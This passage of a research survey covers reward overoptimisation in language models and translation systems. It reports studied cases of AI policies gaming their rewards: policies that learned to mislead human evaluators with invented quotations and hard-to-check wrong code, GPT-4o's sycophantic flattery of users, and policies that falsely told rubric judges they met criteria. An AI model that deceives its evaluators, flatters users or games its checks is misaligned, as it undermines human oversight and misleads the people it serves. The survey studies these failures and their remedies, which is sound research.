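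Rafailov and colleagues offer an explanation for how a policy can go wrong even when training never tests new text against a reward. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the starting model finds A and B equally likely. The data contain one comparison in which A beats B and another in which B beats A. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B, so it is at its minimum whenever they are equal. A policy that gives A and B 50% each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and C 98%, although nobody has judged C. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the training data.

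GPT-4's judgements can differ from human ones, and its biases could shift the peak. Still, the results show that a fixed set of responses doesn't protect a policy from overoptimisation.

### Policies that became more convincing

In these experiments, the chosen judge could see that quality had fallen. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied tasks where the judge might miss such a drop. (A different team wrote *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*.) They used two kinds of problem with known answers and asked people to evaluate a policy's work before and after training.

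In the first task, the policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question and argued for it. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Wen and colleagues trained one policy on a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and another on a reward model based on human judgements of similar arguments. In the second task, the policy wrote a program, and experienced student programmers had ten minutes to test it. The reward in this task came from a pair of simple automatic tests, chosen to imitate how people check code, rather than from a reward model.

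Training barely changed how often the policies were correct, but evaluators approved their work more often. The table gives the changes in per cent, except in the second column, which is in percentage points. The last column shows how often evaluators accepted the policy's work on problems it got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' errors | Wrong work accepted |
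|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They tried at least as hard as they had before the policy was trained, since they still used their full three minutes on the questions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's code.

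The trained policies argued for wrong answers more consistently and backed them with invented quotations and statistics that people found persuasive. Their wrong programs were harder to read, yet often passed every test the evaluators wrote, including tests the policy had never seen. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the policy became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the likely cause was the flawed rewards rather than reinforcement learning itself.

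The policies had only about 7 billion parameters, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. But developers often collect preferences under similar time pressure, so retraining the reward model on new judgements might not correct the problem.

Metric training offers no clear precedent for this failure. People rated Hosking and Riedel's generated questions lower after metric training, and summaries trained on ROUGE were visibly hard to read. However, most of those experiments used human ratings as the final standard, with no separate measure of correctness, so they could not have detected a system that had learned to fool its raters.

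### Gradual decline or sudden collapse?

Quality appears to fall less sharply in the reward-model curves than in the worst results with metrics. The gold score and human preference fell gradually after peaking, whereas a model trained on BLEURT ended up repeating hotel reviews, and errors from COMET-QE were rare at first and then surged.

The horizontal axis doesn't explain the difference. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A curve that is smooth in d is therefore also fairly smooth over training.

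Averaging is a more likely part of the explanation. Gao and colleagues note that single prompts don't follow the clean trend of the average, so some responses can fail abruptly while the mean declines slowly. Best-of-n selection can also only choose from what the starting policy already writes. If a fault occurs once in a million responses, it will appear among 60,000 candidates for only about 6% of prompts, whereas reinforcement learning can make it common.

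A gold model may also fail to detect a collapse in output quality, as COMET did when a translation system trained on COMET-QE wrote in the wrong language.

The Reddit policy at 250 nats suggests that optimising hard enough against a reward model can produce something close to collapse. The policy repeated the same odd phrases across posts, as the BLEURT-trained system repeated its hotel review, but it still adapted them to each post. Unlike the hotel review, its summaries had to have some connection to the source text to score well.

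Before text quality peaks, a proxy exaggerates a real improvement, just as BLEURT exaggerated the gain when researchers used it to choose translations. Developers can find the peak by having people rate samples throughout training, provided the raters can recognise good work. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, this check would have wrongly shown steady improvement.

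## Translation competitions and deployed chatbots

Developers also optimise systems for scores to win competitions or release products. These cases show whether the problems found in experiments occur in practice, but they rarely reveal the cause, since developers usually change several things at once. The best-documented cases are in translation, because people rate many of the systems that compete at WMT every year.

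### How the 2025 automatic ranking worked

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems, of which participating teams submitted 36 and the organisers added 24 language models and translation services. That was too many for people to rate, so the organisers used an automatic ranking called AutoRank to choose about 18 systems per language pair for human evaluation. They reserved eight of those places for "constrained" systems, which have fewer than 20 billion parameters and public weights.

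For most language pairs, AutoRank combined five scores:

- Two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, graded translations without a reference. Both used GEMBA-ESA, a standard prompt modelled on the ESA rating method.
- Two learned metrics, MetricX-24 and XCOMET-XL, used a reference.
- CometKiwi-XL, a quality estimator, used only the source.

The organisers put each metric's scores on a common scale:

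standardised score = (system's score − median score) / (best score − 25th-percentile score)

If five systems score 90, 86, 84, 80 and 40, the median is 84 and the 25th percentile is 80, so the second-best system gets (86 − 84)/(90 − 80) = 0.2. If the divisor were the full range of 50, the one very bad system would shrink the differences among the others.

AutoRank is the equally weighted average of these standardised scores, rescaled so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets the total number of systems. A system with an AutoRank of 4.0 is therefore not necessarily in fourth place. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the organisers used only the overlap metric chrF++, because nobody had established that the other metrics work for those languages.

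*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic results might favour systems that use quality estimation or minimum Bayes risk decoding to choose among candidate translations. The organisers had included the LLM judges partly to reduce this bias, but some teams had used the same GEMBA method as a reward model.

### Shy-hunyuan-MT

Shy-hunyuan-MT is a translation system with 7 billion parameters, built on Tencent's Hunyuan language model. It ranked first on AutoRank in every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. Human raters preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, which ranked first or tied for first among machine systems in 14 of the 16 pairs they rated.

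The table gives average human scores out of 100 for eight of those pairs. The ranks include the human reference where there was one. A range of ranks means the raters' scores didn't clearly separate neighbouring systems.

| English to | Shy-hunyuan-MT, score | Shy-hunyuan-MT, rank | Gemini 2.5 Pro, score | Gemini 2.5 Pro, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 78.7 | 1–4 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| Czech | 87.1 | 2 | 88.7 | 1 |
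| Chinese | 88.2 | 2–4 | 83.8 | 6–11 |
| Estonian | 70.3 | 5–6 | 78.8 | 2 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 5 | 77.6 | 2 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 8–12 | 85.8 | 2–4 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 11–16 | 60.6 | 4 |
| Bhojpuri | 1.7 | 19 | 94.9 | 1 |

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the system's training may explain why its automatic rank was so much better than its human one, which would make this a case of metric interference across a whole competition. They report that Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained by reinforcement learning, with XCOMET-XXL scores and GEMBA grades from the language model DeepSeek V3 as rewards. Three of AutoRank's five scores were closely related to these rewards. XCOMET-XL is a smaller version of XCOMET-XXL, and the two LLM judges used GEMBA with different models.

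The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. The overview of submissions in the same report lists only fine-tuning and preference tuning for Shy-hunyuan-MT, so it's unclear how large a part reinforcement learning played. The system also came first on chrF++ for Maasai, although human raters placed it sixth. Training on XCOMET and GEMBA can't have inflated a chrF++ score directly. The Maasai result is weak evidence about quality, however, because even the best system scored only 9.8 out of 100.

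Egyptian Arabic shows that metrics can produce the same pattern without any tuning when they fail to detect a type of error. Among the systems that people rated, the four with the best AutoRank all had human scores below 4, while GPT-4.1 scored 77.0 with a much worse AutoRank. Many systems had written Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian. ONLINE-B, a public translation service that the organisers added to the competition, scored only 1.7, so a very low human score isn't by itself evidence that developers tuned a system on metrics. The GEMBA prompt named the target language, but this evidently wasn't enough to correct the ranking.

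Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a good system. It was the best constrained system in 10 language pairs, and human raters scored it higher than GPT-4.1 for Russian, Czech and Chinese. A machine translation researcher later re-annotated 40 documents translated into Serbian by eight systems and a human translator. Only 15 of the translated segments had no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced seven of them, Shy-hunyuan-MT five and the human translator three. AutoRank seems to have exaggerated a real strength in most languages. But nobody rated the system before its reward training, so the ratings don't measure how much that training helped.

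### One model with and without tuning

Cohere's entry allows a closer comparison, because the organisers also tested Command A, the model it was based on. Cohere added preference tuning, minimum Bayes risk decoding and a reasoning step to that model. People rated both systems in eight language pairs, and the entry had the better AutoRank in all eight. The table shows six of these pairs. Lower AutoRanks and higher human scores are better.

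| Language pair | AutoRank, original | AutoRank, tuned | Human score, original | Human score, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English to Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| English to Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| Czech to German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

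Human scores also rose slightly in the other two pairs, English to Korean and English to Maasai, so the automatic scores matched the direction of change in six of eight pairs. The automatic scores also rose for Czech to German, where human scores fell slightly, and for Egyptian Arabic, where human scores collapsed, probably because the tuned version often switched to Modern Standard Arabic.

This is closer to an experiment than the Shy-hunyuan-MT case, but Cohere made several changes at once, and the organisers collected the original model's translations with their own generic prompt. Command A was also one of AutoRank's two LLM judges. If it favours text from its own family, both versions may have benefited, possibly to different extents.

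### Leaving out the tuned systems

Lavie and colleagues, who organised WMT's separate competition for metrics, tested whether tuned systems had made the metrics less accurate in general. They recalculated system-level agreement using only translation systems that were very unlikely to have been tuned on metrics, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. The table shows the average soft pairwise accuracy over the 14 language pairs with references.

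| Metric | All systems | Without systems probably tuned on metrics |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.551 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |

COMET-22 improved when these systems were excluded, but chrF, BLEU and GPT-4.1 did not. This suggests that COMET-22 had overrated the excluded systems in particular, not that the remaining ones were easier to rank. Its gap to chrF shrank from 0.080 to 0.016, so the excluded systems account for about four-fifths of the gap. They account for much less of CometKiwi's failure, since it ranked the remaining systems only a little better than chance.

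The re-analysis still doesn't prove that tuning was the cause. Lavie and colleagues had to judge which developers had probably tuned on metrics, and the systems they removed differed from the rest in other ways, as many were small models specialised in translation. If COMET-22 overrates such models for some other reason, perhaps because their training data resemble its own, removing them would have raised its agreement too.

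### The 2026 competition

WMT (2026) announced that its 2026 competition would no longer use a preliminary automatic ranking to filter systems. People would rate every team's main system unless it was obviously broken. The new rating method makes this affordable by collecting more judgements where they are most useful.

One entry in that competition, *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026), used metrics to select machine translations as substitute references for language pairs that had no human ones. Seven models translated 3,277 documents, mostly under several prompts, and three quality estimators scored all the candidates. The first selection rule, which combined ranks from MetricX and CometKiwi, picked a translation in the wrong language for about 145 documents. Of the 198 selected translations that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. Researchers had already provoked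 this error by choosing among many candidates from one model, but here it arose in ordinary use with candidates from several models.

The final rule relied mainly on MetricX and penalised translations in the wrong language. Kanojia and colleagues entered its choices in the competition, where human raters scored them alongside other systems' translations. The entry matched the strongest systems in language pairs where the rule had kept a frontier model's translation, but scored up to 17 points lower out of 100 in the others. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both among the seven models, so better candidates were probably available.

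There were signs of the problem in the 2025 data. On the translations that human raters had scored highest that year, MetricX's correlation with the human scores was 0.50 and CometKiwi's was only 0.07. Yet across the full pool of 2026 candidates, the three estimators' scores correlated with one another at 0.79 to 0.87. The estimators gave low scores to the same broken translations, which doesn't help much in choosing among good ones.

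### LLM judges inside translation companies

Companies now also use LLM judges to train translation models. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes Cohere's entry for the 2026 competition, which went through five training steps. The fourth was reinforcement learning with an LLM judge's grades as the reward. It improved some scores, especially for accuracy of meaning, but made translations into a few less widely used languages worse. Cohere's researchers blame the judge's weakness in those languages. The average score over 14 languages barely moved, from 80.1 to 80.0. A final round of preference tuning aimed at the damaged languages and skills raised it to 81.8.

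Those averages also come from an LLM judge using the GEMBA prompt, and Cohere had used GEMBA grades to filter much of its training data. On GEMBA, the finished model scored 83.6 and the general model built on the same foundation scored 76.5. On XCOMET, with a different test set, the finished model scored 80.6 and the general model 81.0. Human ratings would be needed to tell whether the finished model's higher GEMBA score reflects an improvement that XCOMET didn't detect or a bias from filtering the training data with GEMBA.

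Tencent's tests of its own translation models raise a similar question. The main score in *Hy-MT3* is the average of two LLM judges' scores, and one of the judges is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The same model in reasoning mode also came first among the systems tested, with 94.1 points to 92.1 for GPT-6.1 Sol. When a different model was the judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped to fourth, though the top four were within 0.6 points of one another. It may have favoured its own translations, but the judges also had different instructions, which could explain the drop.

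### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure in a deployed chatbot involved feedback from ordinary users. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained the failure in a post the following month, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

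OpenAI trains its chatbots with several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI considers this signal generally useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

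Adding a signal can have this effect even if the main one stays the same. Suppose that a frank answer beats a flattering one by 0.5 points on the main signal, while user feedback favours the flattering answer by 1 point. If feedback makes up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer leads by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points. If feedback makes up 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 points, and training pushes the chatbot towards flattery. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI didn't publish the weights it gave each signal.

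Before the release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small number of users seemed to like it in a trial. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It gave more weight to the positive results and went ahead with the release.

The user trial was a weak check, as a related metric would be, because the trial and the new reward signal both depended on whether users liked the responses. If flattery pleases people in the moment, it improves the trial results and raises the reward.

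The case shows that a reward can make a widely used chatbot more harmful without the developer's usual tests detecting it. It doesn't show how much of the harm came from user feedback, because the same update also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and added more recent data. OpenAI thought the changes had looked beneficial separately but might have caused the problem together. To measure the effect of each change, OpenAI would have had to train versions with one change each and compare them, and it published no such comparison.

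It is also unclear whether this was overoptimisation, because users may have liked GPT-4o's responses, as their clicks indicated. If so, a more accurate model of those clicks would not have helped.

### Who can check the results

Outsiders can examine the translation cases because WMT publishes the systems' outputs and the human ratings. Most of the 2025 segments received two ratings, many of them from professional translators or linguists. But the ratings have weaknesses. For English to Ukrainian, raters averaged 23 seconds per segment, or about 0.3 seconds per source word. The correlation between raters' scores was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.23 for Chinese. The Serbian raters heavily but inconsistently penalised some translations just for using the Latin alphabet.

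The ratings are also not fully independent of the competitors. The sponsors who pay for WMT's test translations and human evaluation include Cohere, Google, Microsoft and Tencent, and some of them have systems in the competition. In 2025, Cohere employees rated the English-to-Italian translations. They placed Cohere's entry behind four other systems, so there is no sign that they favoured it, and anyone can download the scores to check.

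Companies' internal reward models have no public test of this kind. Chatbot Arena publishes votes on finished chatbots, but it doesn't test the reward models that shaped them, and its voters may reward agreeableness as ChatGPT's users did. Lavie and colleagues could investigate tuning by removing systems from a public dataset and recalculating the results. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for GPT-4o without the responses, user feedback and reward scores from its training.

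## Remedies tried in both fields

Researchers in both fields have tried to make scores harder to exploit, to limit how far optimisation goes, and to correct inflated scores afterwards. Most of these remedies delay overoptimisation or remove a known fault. The most thoroughly tested remedy is to combine several scores, in the hope that they don't all overrate the same outputs.

### Combining metrics

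Kovacs and colleagues used single metrics to choose among Gemini's translations, and human raters saw no general benefit. They also tested combinations, in which each metric ranks the 128 candidates and the system outputs the one with the best average rank. The most successful combination included both neural and overlap metrics. Across six language pairs, with 400 source texts each, human raters found significantly fewer or milder errors in the translations it chose than in Gemini's greedy output. The table gives average MQM penalties for some of these texts, where lower is better.

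| Texts | Greedy output | Chosen by MetricX | Chosen by the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, news | 1.95 | 3.47 | 2.16 |
| English to German, user reviews | 3.66 | 3.30 | 2.81 |
| English to German, speech | 3.59 | 3.37 | 2.88 |
| Chinese to English, news | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| Chinese to English, user reviews | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.06 |
| Chinese to English, manuals | 1.70 | 2.60 | 1.58 |

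The combination beat the greedy output on everything here except news, though only one rater judged each translation. It helped, for example, with a Chinese sentence in which a seller says that an order hasn't shipped yet. MetricX gave its highest score to a translation in which the seller has none in stock, but CometKiwi and COMET-22 gave that translation lower scores, so the combination did not select it.

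Computation grows with every metric added. Kovacs and colleagues also tried using quality estimators to cut the candidates to 32 first. With that step, a combination of metrics took less computation than ordinary minimum Bayes risk decoding with one metric.

Combining metrics also helped in training. When Yan and colleagues trained a system on BLEURT and COMET together, the hotel reviews disappeared and scores on COMET and UniTE rose by about 14%. Nobody rated those translations, so they could still contain errors that neither metric detects.

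### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiments of Gao and colleagues with open models. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways to combine the scores:

mean = average of the five scores

worst case = lowest of the five scores

uncertainty-weighted = average − λ × variance of the five scores

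Suppose four reward models give a bad response 1 point and the fifth wrongly gives it 6, while all five give a better response 1.5. The bad response has the higher mean score, 2 against 1.5. The worst-case rule scores the better response higher, 1.5 against 1, and so does the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 0.5, 1.5 against 0.

In best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 candidates, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimisation, even when Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels. With flipped labels, the mean did overoptimise, but all three rules raised the final gold score by up to about 75% compared with a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it.

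Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5, each with a different random seed, and trained five reward models from each copy. All reward models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but two with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

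Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members had different pretraining than when they shared it. In summarisation, the summaries chosen by ensembles with different pretraining beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. These figures may be too high because a larger reward model trained on the same preferences picked the winners. After reinforcement learning, a separate judge, the language model PaLM 2, detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model did.

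Even the more varied ensemble had faults that all its members shared. About half the answers from a chatbot trained on it were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries instead became short and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that a policy can move far from the training data, to outputs that every member scores wrongly in the same way. Because those scores agree, a penalty for disagreement does not lower them.

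The labels probably explain part of the difference between the two studies. Coste and colleagues used the same gold model for the labels and the final scoring, so a bias that the proxies learned from it couldn't count as an error.

Averaging scores helps less when their errors are correlated. In the earlier best-of-100 example, averaging five scores would raise the expected quality of the chosen output from 1.77 to 2.29 if their errors were independent, but only to 1.98 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, averaging more scores could not raise it above 2.05.

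LLM judges have the same problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several evaluators together gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator on school mathematics problems. But with long training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

An ensemble therefore removes errors that only some of its members make, and at best delays the exploitation of errors they all share. It also takes more memory and computation than a single reward model, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) tries to estimate uncertainty from just one. Varied pretraining, the most useful kind of variety in these experiments, also takes the most computation.

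### References and checkable answers

A score is harder to exploit if it depends on facts about the particular input. A reference can supply these facts, but only if the metric relies on it, which BLEURT evidently didn't when it scored the hotel review highly. The reference also has to be correct. *REBEAL* (2026) corrupted references in seven ways and re-ranked nine translation systems with each. Five of these corruptions each reversed at most two of the 36 system pairs. Swapping names reversed eight pairs for chrF and BERTScore, but only two or three for XCOMET and MetricX. Using references in the wrong language hardly affected chrF's ranking but changed those of the learned metrics.

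In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, so a fluent wrong answer gets no reward. This removes errors that come from the scorer's taste, but a weak check still allows other errors. The policy that learned to write convincing wrong programs was rewarded for passing two simple automatic tests. Liu and colleagues partly applied the same idea when they added language and word-alignment checks to MetricX, and each check removed one known fault.

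### Rubrics

Most requests to a chatbot have neither one right answer nor an obvious reference. Developers increasingly use rubrics for them, which are lists of criteria written for a particular prompt. An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share that it accepts:

reward = total weight of the criteria marked as met / total weight of all criteria

If a judge scores a text on three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the text fails only the last, the reward is 0.8. Gehrmann notes that such detailed scoring brings reward models closer to evaluation metrics, which usually measure specific qualities.

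Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with either the cheap GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. Three frontier models checked the judge by grading the same responses. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and counted those that all three frontier models rejected.

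With GPT-4o-mini, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both judges often mistakenly accepted responses that met only part of a criterion or touched on the right topic without making the required point.

A better judge reduces these errors but costs more, and it can't fix an incomplete rubric. The three frontier models preferred the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model on 85.8% of medical prompts when they graded by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

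About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain, and under 9% to avoiding errors and other faults. ROUGE's recall has the same weakness. Summarisation contests limited this weakness by setting target lengths, but these are harder to set for medical advice.

A policy can also tell the judge that its response satisfies the rubric. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy did this increasingly often when the explanation or derivation that the rubric asked for was missing. After 600 training steps, all eight responses to 41% of prompts received full marks, so the scores no longer distinguished them. The researchers regraded suspicious responses with a judge that had to quote the text supporting each mark, which exposes empty claims but takes extra computation.

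Other work tries to prevent or detect the exploits. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the policy doesn't keep optimising the same rubric, but it can't add a penalty that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training starts, so it helps only with defects found by then. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in a judge to show when a policy begins to exploit them. This lets researchers test detection methods, but real judges have biases that nobody planted.

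### New human labels

WMT gives metric developers new ratings every year, so they can keep retraining their metrics on newer systems. The benefit is hard to see in the 2025 results. MetricX-25 was trained on ratings up to at least 2023, yet it ranked systems no better than COMET-22, which is three years older. The two metrics differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of retraining.

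WMT's ratings also cover whatever systems teams enter, rather than targeting outputs that a particular metric overrates. Kovacs and colleagues suggest collecting ratings of translations that a metric has chosen and training a new metric on them. They expect this to be slow and expensive, and the new metric might not work for other translation systems.

Developers of reward models do something similar when they collect comparisons of the policy's own answers. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic describe an early case in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). For helpfulness, they began with 44,000 comparisons of answers from a model trained without reinforcement learning. They added 52,000 from a system that used an early reward model to choose its answers, and then 22,000 from policies trained with reinforcement learning, which they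 updated roughly once a week for about five weeks.

Reward models had been found to be less accurate when both answers in a pair had high scores. Such answers may be harder to tell apart, their scores are closer together, and the early data contained few of them. New labels address only the last of these problems.

The raters' judgment also limits what new labels can fix. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers on only about 63% of comparisons, and the workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. More labels from the same workers would teach a reward model to score such answers higher. New labels can remove a fault that raters notice, but developers must keep paying for more as the policy changes.

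*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the resources needed by fitting a small formula instead of retraining a network. It combines existing metrics with criteria written by a language model, and sets their weights by regression on fewer than 100 human ratings. On product descriptions, its Kendall correlation with human ratings was 0.38, compared with 0.27 for an ordinary LLM judge. Ryan and colleagues report that it worked as well as a verifiable reward for improving a system. At a correlation of 0.38, however, the metric still makes many errors that a policy could exploit under stronger optimisation.

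### Staying close to the starting model

Other safeguards leave the score as it is and restrict the policy. When Yan and colleagues mixed ordinary next-word training into their objective, they used:

loss = λ × metric risk + (1 − λ) × next-word loss on human translations

A system that answers every sentence with a hotel review assigns the human translations a very low probability, so the second term becomes large. The mixture prevented the collapse but produced a smaller gain. Early in training, before the collapse, training on BLEURT alone had raised BLEURT, COMET and UniTE scores more than the mixture did, though BLEU and BERTScore had already begun to fall.

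The KL penalty pulls the policy towards its starting model rather than towards human text, so it needs no references. But it discourages good changes as well as bad ones, and Eisenstein and colleagues point out that it doesn't correct the reward model's errors. Coste and colleagues found that with a single reward model, avoiding overoptimisation took a penalty weight of 0.2, which removed much of the policy's improvement. With a cautious ensemble, a weight of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced the improvement. The right weight depends on the reward, however. When Liu and colleagues trained models on MetricX, a weight of 0.01 didn't stop the models from writing in the wrong language.

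Both methods delay the failure, though the KL penalty may not if a heavy-tailed error allows an exploit at very little KL divergence, as in the calculation by Kwa and colleagues.

### Stopping early

A developer can also stop training before quality falls, but can't tell when to stop from the score used in training. Yan and colleagues kept the version of their system with the highest BLEURT score, and that version produced the hotel reviews. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward was still rising at the end. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

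One possible check is a second reward model trained on different preference data. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and found that the two models' scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that this divergence may understate the problem, because both reward models had the same pretraining.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that requires no second judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write a response, and then calculate how probable that response would be if the policy hadn't seen the rubric:

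gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If those averages correspond to token probabilities of 0.45 without the rubric and 0.50 with it, the gap is ln 0.45 − ln 0.50, or about −0.11. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In the four main training runs, the gap correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the score from the three frontier models, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other.

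This detector is promising, though the researchers ran each setting only once. It also uses the rubric as its standard, so if the rubric does not penalise padding, a policy that pads its answers can keep improving by this measure.

### MINTADJUST

Pombal and colleagues leave the system alone and correct its score. Their method, MINTADJUST, is for cases of metric interference. For a system that used COMET to choose its outputs, it has three steps:

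1. Take translations from one or more systems that didn't use COMET, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a regression model to predict each translation's COMET score from its scores on the other metrics.
3. Score the tuned system's translations with the other metrics, and replace their COMET scores with the predicted ones.

Suppose ordinary translations with certain scores on chrF, MetricX and the other metrics average 0.84 on COMET. If a translation from the tuned system has the same scores on those metrics but 0.88 on COMET, MINTADJUST lowers its COMET score to 0.84. The method requires no human ratings.

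The test case was a version of Tower-v2 from WMT's 2024 competition that used COMET for minimum Bayes risk decoding. It ranked first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in human evaluation. Pombal and colleagues trained the regression model, a set of 1,000 small decision trees, on the same system's greedy translations. The table gives soft pairwise accuracy for comparisons between Tower-v2 and other systems. AutoRank here is an average of the other metrics in the study.

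| Score | All systems | Strongest systems only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| AutoRank | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

MINTADJUST came first, but its lead over uncorrected COMET was negligible across all systems and only 0.007 among the strongest. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems scored 0.866 across all systems, compared with 0.834 for AutoRank with the same metrics. This version was the best of 18 tried on the same test data, so some of its advantage may be luck.

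MINTADJUST depends on having systems that nobody tuned on the metric it corrects. These may become hard to find, since developers also use metrics to filter training data. The other metrics' scores may be inflated too. If they all overrate text with the same fault, the predicted COMET score will also be too high, so MINTADJUST can correct only the inflation that the metrics don't share.

A developer could try the same correction on a reward model, using the starting policy's responses as the untuned sample. Pombal and colleagues tested it only on translations chosen by COMET. After long training, a policy may write text unlike anything in that sample, and the regression model would then have no comparable responses to learn from.
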